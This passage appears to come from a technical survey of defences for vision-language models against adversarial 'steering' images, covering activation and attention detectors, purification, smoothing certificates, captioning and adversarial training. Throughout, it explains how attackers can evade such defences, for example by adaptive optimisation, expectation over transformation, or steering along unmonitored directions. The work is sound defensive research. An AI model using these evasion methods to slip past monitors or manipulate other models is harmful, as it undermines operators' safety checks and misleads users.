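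PIP raised more false alarms when the same classifier was tested on images from ImageNet, a collection it had not been trained on. It detected 93.8% of attacks but flagged about 10% of clean pictures. Zhang and colleagues also report a 10% false positive rate on the original collection when the test attack targeted the vision encoder, and they attribute this to the change of attack. That explanation is doubtful, because the classifier was the same and changing the attack does not alter the clean images that produce false positives. The reported figures are identical to those for ImageNet, so they may be in the wrong table. Operators can expect the false positive rate to depend on how closely their users' pictures resemble the training photographs.

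PIP is better suited to detecting steering images than attacks tied to one question, because a steering image has to work across many prompts and so will probably affect the unrelated question too. The operator can also run the check without knowing what the user will ask. But attention values only measure how much a position draws from each part of the image, so an attacker could change the information it draws while leaving the attention pattern nearly normal. Whether VISOR images do this is an open question that a fairly small experiment could answer.

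### Measuring activations along a chosen direction

VISOR optimises an image until it moves a model's activations along a steering vector. A defender who has the same vector can measure that movement directly. With $h(x,p)$ for the activation produced by image $x$ and prompt $p$, the score is the projection onto the vector $v$:

$$s(x,p) = \frac{v \cdot h(x,p)}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the image does its job perfectly, the activation equals $h(x_0,p) + \alpha v$, where $x_0$ is the neutral baseline image. Substituting this into the score gives

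$$s(x,p) - s(x_0,p) = \alpha \lVert v \rVert$$

The rise in the score therefore exactly equals the amount of steering. An imperfect image raises the score less, but it also steers less along that direction. No other kind of detector has such a close connection to the attack. The check takes little extra computation because the model computes these activations anyway. Comparing each input with the baseline image would require running the model a second time, but would cancel some of the variation between prompts.

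The closest published results again concern jailbreaks. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (2024) introduces NEARSIDE, which learns one direction from the difference between the model's activations on attacked and clean images. It projects the activations for each new input onto this direction and compares the result with a threshold set from known examples. The table gives its results on LLaVA for jailbreak images with different limits on pixel changes. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates, assuming each test had 100 attacked and 100 clean samples.

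| Budget for pixel changes | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 70% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 89% | 2% |
| No limit | 98% | 0% |

Samples of this size cannot establish a very low false positive rate. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 clean images could still have a true false positive rate of about 3%.

NEARSIDE's direction separates attacked inputs from clean ones, and it was learned from one family of jailbreaks. A steering image made with a different objective may move the activations in another direction. A more specific detector would project the activations onto a separate steering vector for each behaviour, such as refusal or sycophancy, but it would protect only against behaviours that the defender had thought to measure. A bank that monitors agreement and refusal could still miss an image that makes its loan screener give less weight to debt.

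A detector can also miss a steering image because of the activation direction it monitors. *HiddenDetect* (2025) measures how strongly a VLM's hidden states point towards refusal and treats a strong signal as evidence of an unsafe request, on the premise that this signal often remains even when a jailbreak gets the model to comply. An image that lowers refusal pushes the same activations the other way. It could therefore weaken the signal and escape detection, unless the detector also flags unusually weak signals.

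Ordinary inputs also move a model's activations along these directions. A photograph of a wound may make a model more cautious, and a friendly prompt may make it more agreeable. An alarm therefore shows that the model is in an unusual state but doesn't prove that someone put it there deliberately. For some operators the state alone is reason enough to act, and they could use steering themselves to push the activations back.

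A company that uses a closed model over the internet cannot run PIP or NEARSIDE unless the supplier offers them, because both need access to the model's internals. It could put CIDER, MirrorCheck or JailGuard in front of the model without that access.

### Static and doctored photographs

The strongest published steering images have no limit on pixel changes and look like visual static, so an operator may be able to catch them without any of these detectors. A simple measure of local variation should separate most of them from photographs and scanned forms, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in those images and often don't in static. A loan screening system can reject static because it isn't proof of income. Filtering is harder for a public chatbot because people also send it glitch art, textures and pictures from faulty cameras.

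Rejecting images that look like static forces the attacker to hide the signal in a plausible picture. Bailey and colleagues made images that imitate a written prompt, but these rarely worked when pixel changes were limited to 8/255. If steering images behave the same way, the attacker needs fairly large changes. NEARSIDE detected 70% to 89% of jailbreaks with changes from 16/255 to 64/255.

Images that stop a model from refusing are especially worrying because small changes can be enough. Bailey and colleagues usually broke LLaVA's refusals even with a perturbation budget of 8/255, smaller than any in the NEARSIDE test. PIP did well at 8/255, the budget used for its training attacks, but its detection rate dropped to 82.8% at 4/255 and 38.2% at 2/255. Those figures come from attacks that made a different model answer wrongly, so they don't show how well PIP would detect a small change that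 lowers refusals.

A useful experiment would test each detector on steering images at several perturbation budgets, with ordinary photographs as a control for false alarms. A second control, random static of the same strength but with no steering effect, would show whether the detector responds to steering or only to noise. A detector that flags all static could still be useful, but its success on unconstrained VISOR images would not show whether it could detect a doctored payslip.

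### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most images that people send to a VLM are harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images a day, 10 of them hostile, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the detector will raise 9.5 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need around 83 hours to get through one day's alarms.

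Most published detectors would do worse. The next table applies their measured false positive rates to a million harmless images. The table omits MirrorCheck because its main results give only overall accuracy.

| Detector and test | Attacks detected | False positive rate | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, harmful requests | 79.7% | 5% by design | 50,000 |
| JailGuard, mixed image attacks | 88.3% | 20.7% | 207,000 |
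| PIP, familiar photo collection | 96.5% | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| PIP, new photo collection | 93.8% | 10.0% | 100,000 |
| NEARSIDE, 64/255 | 89.0% | 2.0% | 20,000 |

For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Showing that a detector's rate is that low would take a test on roughly 300,000 clean images with no false alarms. None of the detectors in the table was tested on more than 1,000 clean images, so even a perfect score could not have shown this.

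A projection detector would have to separate steered from ordinary inputs very cleanly to catch 95% of steering images while wrongly flagging only one ordinary input in 100,000. If ordinary scores followed a normal distribution, that false positive rate would put the threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, and a steering image would have to raise the score by about 5.9 standard deviations to be caught 95% of the time. VISOR reports changes in answers but not the spread of these scores, so its results don't show whether real steering images move activations that far.

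Combining detectors reduces false positives less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because the same unusual images tend to trigger false alarms repeatedly. Two detectors with independent mistakes and a 1% false positive rate each would both flag only 100 harmless images in a million. Zhang and colleagues tested PIP on ImageNet pictures, rejecting a picture only if three unrelated questions all raised alarms. Independent mistakes would have cut the false positive rate from 10% to 0.1%, but it fell only to about 5.7%. Detectors that rely on different evidence, such as altered copies and activations, might share fewer mistakes.

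The full MirrorCheck process takes about 15 seconds per image, so checking a million images a day would require about 174 graphics processors running around the clock. Fares and colleagues report that using fewer image-generation steps reduces the time to 1.2 seconds with a small loss of accuracy. An operator could also run a fast check on every image and a slower one only on suspicious images.

False alarms are easier to handle in a small system with a lot at stake. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a loan screener that handles 500 documents a day would wrongly flag about five, and a member of staff could read those in full. A false alarm also does less harm when the document is sent to a person, which causes a delay, than when it is rejected, which denies service to an honest customer. Detection therefore makes more sense for a bank's document queue than as an automatic block on a public chatbot.

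### Attackers who know the detector

All the detection rates so far were measured against attackers who ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker, as in the VLMShield tests, adds a penalty for suspicious scores to the loss. Trying several pixel budgets, as in the NEARSIDE results, is useful but isn't an adaptive test, because the attacker still doesn't try to avoid the detector.

Work on image classifiers showed some time ago that detectors need to be tested against attacks designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past all ten published detectors they examined, using loss functions designed for the purpose. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in the material a model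 reads. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They were mainly text attacks, so the success rates don't carry over to steering images, but detectors for steering images need the same kind of testing.

Fares and colleagues made a serious attempt at an adaptive test of MirrorCheck on images. The detector picks its drawing model and image encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders, so that an attacker cannot prepare for one fixed set. The attacker in the test knew every component but not which ones the detector would pick. Captions consist of separate words, which blocks the gradient that PGD needs, so the researchers trained a small network on 34,000 examples to approximate it. They also averaged over the detector's random choices. Against attacks with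 a budget of 8/255 and 100 optimisation steps, MirrorCheck's accuracy was above 98% when it used seven or more encoders.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because the test used just ten pairs of images and targets. The adaptive attack also did worse than a comparable attack that ignored the detector, against which MirrorCheck's accuracy was about 92% with ten encoders in the main experiments on the same VLM. An attacker who knows about the detector should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can ignore that knowledge. Unless the two accuracy figures measure different things, the optimisation most likely worked poorly, and a better attack might succeed.

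*JailGuard* tested an adaptive attack only on text, where inserting harmless sentences with many repeated words lowered the accuracy of individual text alterations by up to six percentage points. It did not test images optimised to survive rotation and blurring, which an attacker could make by averaging the loss over altered copies. The papers on CIDER and PIP report no adaptive tests. PIP looks vulnerable because the operator may use the same question for every image, and an attacker with the model's weights can compute the attention values. Drawing the question at random from a large set would make the attack harder, but each question needs its own classifier.

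A detector based on the steering vector itself should be harder to evade, since anything that lowers the score also weakens the steering along that direction. The VLMShield tests showed a similar trade-off for jailbreaks. But an attacker can change the model's answers without reproducing that particular vector. Each layer's activations in LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model have thousands of dimensions, so a different combination of changes might produce the same agreeable answer while leaving the monitored projection normal. The attacker could also begin the steering in layers after the one the defender monitors. Monitoring several layers and directions would leave the attacker fewer options, but each added monitor would produce false alarms of its own.

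## Can processing the image remove the steering signal?

An operator can also process every image before the VLM receives it, without first checking whether it is hostile. This is called purification, which means changing the pixels enough to disrupt an adversarial signal while keeping the visible content. Purification raises no alarms for staff to review, but it alters every honest user's images too.

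### Why small changes can be fragile

A small change to one pixel has almost no effect on a VLM. A perturbation works because it combines hundreds of thousands of tiny changes that push the same way. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to colour value $i$, and $g_i$ the rate at which that value moves the model towards the attacker's goal. For small changes, the total shift is roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

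PGD tends to give each $\delta_i$ the same sign as its $g_i$, so that the terms add up. A 336 by 336 pixel image has 338,688 colour values. If every $g_i$ were the same size, the aligned changes would have about 580 times the effect of random changes of equal size, because random changes mostly cancel out. Processing the image can destroy this alignment. Reversing the sign of a quarter of the changes would halve the effect, and reversing half of them at random would remove it.

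By the same formula, random noise is a weak purifier because it leaves the perturbation in place and adds changes whose effects mostly cancel each other out. Noise can still break an attack, because a VLM's response isn't really linear and an image tuned to exact pixel values may stop working when those values change slightly. Compression, blur and resizing, by contrast, alter the perturbation itself.

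### Resizing, compression and blur

Resizing and blurring replace pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. Changes that alternate from one pixel to the next cancel out, while gradual changes remain.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, which measure patterns from coarse to fine. It rounds each coefficient to a multiple of its own fixed step, so any coefficient below half a step becomes zero. For brightness, the steps run from 10 to 121 in the JPEG standard's example table, which common software uses at quality 50, and from about 2 to 24 at quality 90. A perturbation limited to 8/255 per pixel has coefficients with a typical size of 8 at most. Quality 50 should therefore erase most of its fine detail in smooth parts of a picture, and quality 90 should keep much more. Random static that uses the full colour range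 has coefficients of around 74, many of which survive even at quality 50. Compression is therefore probably less effective against the unconstrained VISOR images than against a doctored payslip, though the VISOR images are much easier to spot.

Phute and Balakrishnan report no purification test in the VISOR paper. The closest published test is in *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), a defensive method that alters photographs so that VLMs stop disclosing the age, gender, race, eye colour or weight of the people in them. Like VISOR, it optimises pixels to reproduce the effect of steering vectors. Its perturbation budget is 26/255. One set of perturbations makes LLaVA-1.5 leave these traits out of its descriptions, and another makes it refuse direct questions about them. The table shows how much of each effect remained after processing.

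| Processing of the altered photograph | Reduction in trait words | Refusal of direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Resizing to 90% | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 50.5% | 44.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 29.4% | 23.7% |

Mild resizing barely reduced the steering, while compressing the images at quality 50 removed about half of one steering effect and 70% of the other. LLaVA-1.5 refused 2.8% of the direct questions about unaltered photographs. Its refusal rate with the compressed steering images was still more than eight times that, even though nobody had optimised them to survive compression.

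The result covers one model and images that raise refusal, whereas an attacker usually wants to lower it. Xing and colleagues also report compression results only for fairly large image changes, of 26/255, although they reached a similar refusal rate with changes of only 8/255. The smaller changes are probably easier to remove.

Xing and colleagues say that compression at quality 50 visibly degrades images, but *RECAP* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, describes the artefacts as subtle at quality 30 and nearly imperceptible at quality 70. An operator could therefore probably compress ordinary photographs fairly hard without users noticing.

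Blur and pixelation reduce accuracy more. *PrivMark* includes both as simple privacy methods and measures accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require both a picture and outside knowledge. Blur lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 58.1% on LLaVA-1.5, from 60.6% to 52.8% on InternVL3 and from 63.1% to 38.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. Pixelation lowered it by between 9 and 16 points. A purifier might work with milder settings than a method meant to hide people's traits, but the loss varies so much between models that an operator has to measure it on its own system.

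### Diffusion purification and self-interpreting images

Diffusion purification removes a perturbation by burying it. The best-known version, DiffPure, first adds random noise $\xi$ to the picture:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,(x + \delta) + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\xi$$

The factor $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise $t$ increases, so the perturbation $\delta$ shrinks while the noise grows. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. If the noise was much stronger than the perturbation, the attacked picture is almost indistinguishable from a clean one once noise is added, and the model rebuilds a plausible image from the coarse content. The perturbation survives if there is too little noise, but too much noise forces the model to invent detail.

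In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this method, along with JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, against self-interpreting images. Such an image still looks like the original, and a VLM still answers questions about what it shows, but with a slant chosen by the attacker. In one example, a user shows LLaVA a chart of a falling share price and asks how the drop might affect investors' confidence. The model warns of a loss of confidence when given the clean chart, but calls the drop an opportunity to buy when the chart has been altered to produce a positive spin.

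These count as steering images here because they work across many questions, but their makers optimise them for output text instead of activations. Zhang and colleagues took 15 photographs and had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each, with answers that had the desired slant. They altered the photographs using PGD with a budget of 32/255 to make those answers more likely, training on 40% of the questions and testing on the rest. The twelve goals covered tone, formality, language and political bias, as well as advertising a cryptocurrency scheme and inserting a malicious link.

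The images' success varied widely. On MiniGPT-4, they raised the share of positive answers from 18% to 44% and of negative answers from 16% to 33%. Answers with a Republican slant rose from 0% to 45% and those with a Democratic slant from 0% to 38%, both well above what an explicit written instruction achieved. On LLaVA, the image meant to produce negative answers raised their share only from 3% to 5%. A separate model judged about 96% of the steered answers relevant to the question and the picture, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. The images didn't transfer to GPT-4o, where those meant to produce positive answers produced slightly fewer of them than clean images did.

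The defence tests used MiniGPT-4 and the goals for tone. The next table gives the percentage of answers with the intended tone, first for the ordinary attack and then for an adaptive attack that puts the signal in a visible patch. That attack trains the patch to work at varying positions, using a technique from Bailey and colleagues.

| Processing | Positive, whole image | Negative, whole image | Positive, patch | Negative, patch |
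|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 33 | 54 | 33 |
| JPEG | 23 | 10 | 52 | 26 |
| Gaussian noise | 66 | 32 | 55 | 32 |
| DiffPure | 23 | 11 | 25 | 18 |

After JPEG compression or DiffPure, images with the ordinary attack produced positive and negative answers about as often as clean images do (18% and 16%), but adding noise did not have this effect. According to the paper's text, all three methods blocked the ordinary attack, yet in its figures positive answers were more common with noise than without it. This may be a misprint, though noise also failed against the patch.

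The patch almost completely defeated JPEG compression. Zhang and colleagues write that it improved the attack against every defence they evaluated, but DiffPure still held the rates to 25% and 18%, close to those for clean images. This is the best result for purification here, but an attack designed around DiffPure might do better, because the patch was trained to survive changes of position, not the diffusion process. Zhang and colleagues call their defences and adaptive attacks preliminary. They also note that visible patches aren't stealthy, and that creating a hidden attack that survives this kind of processing remains an open problem.

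They also tried a detector that compares an image's embedding with those of flipped, blurred or compressed copies. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.860 for clean images and 0.605 for adversarial ones. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.452 and 0.396, and the two groups overlapped so much that the method may not work on that model.

### Voting over noisy copies

Smoothing methods give the VLM several randomised copies of an image, as JailGuard does, and return an answer that most of them support.

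*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes nine copies of the image with added Gaussian noise and keeps the original. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 colour levels. The VLM answers the question for all ten versions. A text encoder turns the answers into vectors, a clustering algorithm splits them into two groups, and SmoothGuard returns the answer nearest the centre of the larger group.

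The test paired harmful requests with one universal jailbreak image per model, made by a method based on that of Qi, Henderson and colleagues. SmoothGuard reduced the average attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 41.4% to 23.5%. On Qwen2.5-VL, where the attack rarely worked even without the defence, the rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8%. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, the success rate fell from 58.8% without the defence to 30.9% at a noise level of 0.1 and about 26% at 0.3, with no consistent gain beyond that. Accuracy on questions about which objects a picture contains was highest at noise levels between 0.1 and 0.2 and declined after 0.3. These figures compare an undefended model with the whole procedure, so they don't show how much protection the voting adds beyond the noise alone.

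Suppose an operator uses five copies, and each has a probability $s$ of producing a steered answer. If the copies were independent, the probability that at least three are steered would be

$$P(\text{majority steered}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}s^k(1-s)^{5-k}$$

At $s = 0.2$, the three terms are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, so the majority is steered about 6% of the time. At $s = 0.6$, they are 0.3456, 0.2592 and 0.0778, for a total of about 68%. Voting therefore reduces steering when $s$ is below 0.5, meaning that the noise breaks the steering on most copies, and increases it when $s$ is above 0.5.

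Real copies aren't independent, as this calculation assumes. The noise differs, but all five copies contain the same perturbation and go to the same model with the same question. Some images will withstand noise better than others. Suppose a fifth of an attacker's images steer the model every time despite the noise, and the rest never do. The average value of $s$ is still 0.2, but the majority vote is steered on 20% of images instead of 6%, which is no better than using a single noisy copy. An attacker who can test images in advance will send the ones that withstand noise.

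*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SmoothVLM, a defence against attacks confined to a patch of the image. SmoothVLM makes up to ten copies of the picture, blacks out a random 5% to 20% of the pixels in each rather than adding noise, and takes a majority vote. With ten copies, the success rate fell below 5% on 300 patch attacks that had all succeeded against the undefended models. The answers matched the model's original description of the picture in 67% to 95% of cases, so users did not always get a good answer even when the attack failed.

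The vote in SmoothVLM depends on another language model, which judges whether each answer matches the attacker's intended output. The experimenters knew that output, but an operator normally won't, and a steering attack may not aim for any particular text. An operator could take the vote on a loan screener's final decisions, since "approve" and "reject" are easy to count, but it is less obvious what to count when a chatbot gives long, slightly too agreeable answers.

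Steering images also usually spread their signal over the whole picture, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to such attacks.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

Some smoothing methods come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that the vote cannot change for any perturbation below a certain size. In the classic result for image classifiers, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a noisy copy gives the winning answer with probability $p$ above one half, the answer is safe against any perturbation whose length is below

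$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Unlike any empirical test, the guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including adaptive ones that nobody has invented yet.

The certified radius is small, however. With noise of 0.1 and a winning answer on 99% of copies, $R$ is about 0.23. A perturbation that changes all 338,688 colour values by 8/255 has a length of about 18, some 80 times that radius. The certificate would therefore not cover most steering images, even those with hardly visible changes. Certification also takes a lot of computation, and Sun and colleagues put the classic method at 100,000 runs per input. A certificate also doesn't show that the protected answer is correct, so if a model already flatters its users, its flattering answers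 could be certified too.

SmoothVLM's guarantee is of a different type. It gives the probability that the defence succeeds, provided that masking a fraction $q$ of the patch's pixels usually breaks the attack. For a patch of $n$ pixels and a masking rate $r$, the probability $\alpha$ that one copy resists is at least

$$\alpha \ge (1-a-b)\sum_{k=\lceil qn\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{k}r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the attack survives enough masking to disable it in most cases, and $b$ allows for the damage that masking does to the rest of the picture. For example, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels might fail once 10% of it, or 250 pixels, is hidden. Masking 15% of the picture hides about 375 patch pixels on average and almost always at least 250, while masking 5% hides about 125 and almost never reaches 250. If $a$ and $b$ add up to 0.2, each copy has at least a 0.8 chance of resisting the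 attack at the higher rate, and a vote of five copies succeeds about 94% of the time.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about $q$, $a$ and $b$, which Sun and colleagues support with measurements on known attacks. If a new patch kept working under more masking, the assumption would be false and the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Replacing the picture with a caption

A more drastic option is to withhold the image and give the model a description of it instead. ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), the output filter from the VLMShield comparison, does this only when the VLM judges its own first answer harmful. The VLM then describes the image with the request in mind and answers again from the description alone. ECSO takes two calls to the model if the first answer is judged harmless and four if it is judged harmful. Researchers have also combined ECSO with DAVSP, a protective border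 of optimised pixels.

Like other output filters, ECSO would pass a sycophantic answer or a biased recommendation, so the caption step would never run. If the image is still attached when the model judges its own answer, an image that lowers refusals might also influence that check.

An operator could instead replace every image with a caption, so that the pixels never reach the model that makes the decision and cannot steer it directly. But the captioning model still processes the pixels, and the self-interpreting images show that an attacker can slant a description while keeping it relevant to the picture. Using an unrelated model for the captions would help, because the attack would then have to transfer to it.

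Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026) found in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* that ECSO's effect can depend on whether the input includes an image. They tested text jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as computer code or formal logic and use no steering image. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the code version succeeded 83% of the time both with no defence and with ECSO. When the researchers attached an unrelated image showing a line of text about a mountain landscape, ECSO cut the success rate to 10%. The success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points in eight of the ten combinations of model and attack.

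The picture's content made little difference. In the same test, the success rate was 14% with a blank white image and 12% with a natural photograph. Without ECSO, attaching an image changed success rates by only −9 to +1 points. The effect also appeared, at varying strength, on three open models that the researchers ran themselves, so hidden filters at the AI companies cannot explain all of it.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that defences of this type take a different path when an image is present, and that any image will trigger the safety check. But the steps they list for ECSO depend on the model's verdict on its own answer, not on whether an image is present, so the image may instead make the model judge its answer more strictly. Logs of which calls ran with and without the image would help to distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a defence can be installed and still do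 almost nothing for inputs that don't trigger it. An operator who adds captioning as a defence against steering images should check that it runs on the pictures and questions users send.

Attaching an image to every request is not a solution, because it raised refusals of harmless requests to between 20% and 79%, depending on the model, even without ECSO. The researchers then attached the image only when a small detector judged the text to be encoded. This cut refusals of harmless requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 77% to 11%, the normal level. The detector recognised nearly all of the code attacks but only 12% to 16% of the logic attacks, which remained mostly unaffected. An adaptive attacker who supplied an image with instructions aimed at the caption step raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 6% to 24%, still well below the 78% without a defence.

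### What processing destroys

Purification relies on the steering signal being finer or more delicate than the image's content. This is usually true of a photograph of a dog, but in many pictures that businesses process, the content is itself fine detail.

A page of A4 scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 3,500 pixels tall, and 10-point digits on it are about 29 pixels tall. Reducing the page to 336 pixels tall shrinks those digits to less than 3 pixels, too small to read. Blur can make an 8 look like a 3, and it merges neighbouring lines in a chart. Strong compression usually stores colour at lower resolution than brightness, which can make two similar colours in a chart's legend hard to tell apart. In medical images, a small bright spot or a slight change of texture may be the finding a doctor is looking for.

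Diffusion purification can cause errors that are harder to notice than a blurred digit, because the diffusion model may replace a digit with a sharp but wrong one. Zhang and colleagues warn that DiffPure relies on images resembling those its diffusion model was trained on, and that other kinds may require retraining. A bank would need a version trained on documents and a check that purification hasn't changed the income figure.

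The accuracy figures above give little information about these losses, because OK-VQA's questions are about everyday scenes and SmoothGuard's accuracy tests covered objects and general descriptions. The tests in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) are closer to what an operator needs, because they include repeated JPEG compression and, for medical images, defocus blur. A useful purification test would report reading accuracy and any remaining steering on the same payslips, charts or scans, at each strength of processing.

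### Attacks built to survive processing

Just as VISOR sums its loss over many prompts, an attacker can average the loss over many random versions of the picture to make it robust to processing. Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT). With $T$ as a random resize, blur or mask, the attacker looks for

$$\min_x\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}(T(x))\big]$$

A pattern that works only at exact pixel values scores badly on most processed versions of the image, so the optimiser selects patterns that work on many of them. Keeping the defence's random choices secret gives limited protection, because the attacker only needs to know their approximate range. Purifiers therefore need adaptive tests as much as detectors do, but SmoothGuard's published tests don't include any adaptive attacks.

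Making a steering signal that survives processing takes more computation, and the surviving patterns tend to be coarser or stronger, which makes them easier for people and detectors to notice. Processing can therefore be useful even when it doesn't stop a determined attacker, particularly if the operator also rejects images with visible patches or static.

Sun and colleagues ran an EOT attack on SmoothVLM's masking, and it mostly failed. After 8,000 steps, or about 50 minutes on a data-centre processor, the loss was still above the level needed for success. They suggest that VLMs are harder to attack this way than classifiers, because the attacker has to control a whole sequence of words or match hundreds of image embeddings closely. That reasoning applies less well to VISOR, which needs only an approximate match at a few token positions before the answer begins. An EOT version of VISOR might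 therefore be easier to optimise than the attacks that failed against SmoothVLM.

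## Can the model itself be made harder to steer?

Purification leaves the model itself as easy to steer as before. An operator who holds the model's weights can also train the vision encoder so that small pixel changes have less effect, or correct the activations while the model is answering. Both approaches have greatly reduced jailbreak rates in published tests. There seems to be no published test of either on VISOR-type images, so their effect on steering has to be inferred from results on jailbreaks and forced outputs.

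### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the model's training images and teaches the model to answer correctly anyway. For a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, images $x$ and correct outputs $y$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, in which PGD searches for the perturbation $\delta$, within the budget $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. Each training step therefore contains several attack steps, so the method takes much more compute than ordinary training.

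Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided most of the cost by fine-tuning a finished CLIP encoder for two passes over ImageNet, at about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. An earlier method, TeCoA, had trained CLIP to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, which distorted how it represented things outside ImageNet's categories. The newer method, FARE, uses no labels. It compares the encoder in training, $\phi$, with the original one, $\phi_{\text{org}}$:

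$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The loss is small when the new encoder gives every picture $z$ within the budget nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave $x$. Clean pictures keep roughly their old vectors, so the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the language model.

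This should help against steering images too, because a VISOR attacker can reach the language model's activations only through the encoder's output. If the visual tokens barely change, so do the activations, whichever behaviour the attacker is targeting. But a steering image only has to match its target approximately, so even a small remaining change might be useful to an attacker.

FARE worked very well against small perturbations. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5 output six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each. At both 2/255 and 4/255, the attack always succeeded against the original encoder and never against a FARE encoder trained at 4/255. The FARE encoder also made LLaVA less accurate on clean images. Its score for captions on the COCO photo collection fell from 115.5 to 102.4 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. On TextVQA, which asks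 about writing in pictures, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. That loss would matter more for a loan screener that reads payslips than for a photo captioner.

### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) argued that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet had overfitted the encoder to that collection. They trained a CLIP-type encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start, using more than five billion samples from the web. The training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then built two versions of LLaVA on ΔCLIP. ΔLLaVA had ordinary instruction training, and Δ²LLaVA also learned to answer questions about attacked images.

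On ImageNet, ΔCLIP classified 74.8% of clean pictures correctly and 60.0% of pictures attacked at 4/255. FARE scored 70.8% and 35.4%, and the original CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. The next table shows results for complete VLMs, with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 and this version of Δ²LLaVA at 8/255.

| Model | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
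| LLaVA, original CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA, FARE | 106.8 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 4.2 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 76.4 | 42.7 | 17.7 |
| Δ²LLaVA | 108.6 | 81.3 | 38.2 | 22.5 |

ΔLLaVA appears to read clean pictures better than the undefended model, but its encoder is larger and takes higher-resolution input. In a separate comparison, where the undefended model used a CLIP encoder of the same resolution, it scored 46.1% on TextVQA, compared with 45.1% for ΔLLaVA and 38.9% for Δ²LLaVA. The robust encoder therefore lowers the score by about one point, and the second round of adversarial training lowers it by about six more. Even the best model loses about 40% of its reading accuracy under attack at 8/255.

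Wang, Xie and colleagues also repeated the forced-sentence attack with a budget of 16/255, twice that used to train Δ²LLaVA. It succeeded in 3.3% of cases, or two out of 60, compared with 65.0% for FARE and 100% for the original CLIP. This makes the defence look slightly stronger than it is, because only exact copies of the target sentence count as successes. For the sentence "Vaccines are dangerous", the attack never succeeded, but the quality of Δ²LLaVA's captions fell from 101.9 at 8/255 to 52.1 at 16/255, so the attack was still changing the model's answers considerably. That might be enough for an attacker who wants to slant the answers and doesn't care about the exact wording.

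Newer work supports training the encoder first. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained LLaVA around encoders that had been trained on attacked web images and weren't forced to keep CLIP's original vectors. Under strong attacks, this improved on plug-in replacements like FARE by an average of 28 CIDEr points and 11.7% in question-answering accuracy. Adversarial training of the whole VLM added another 1.9 points and 4.3%, but only when the encoder was already robust. With an ordinary encoder, it made the model worse on both clean and attacked images. Wang, Xie and colleagues had earlier tried it with the original CLIP, and the resulting model didn't work at all.

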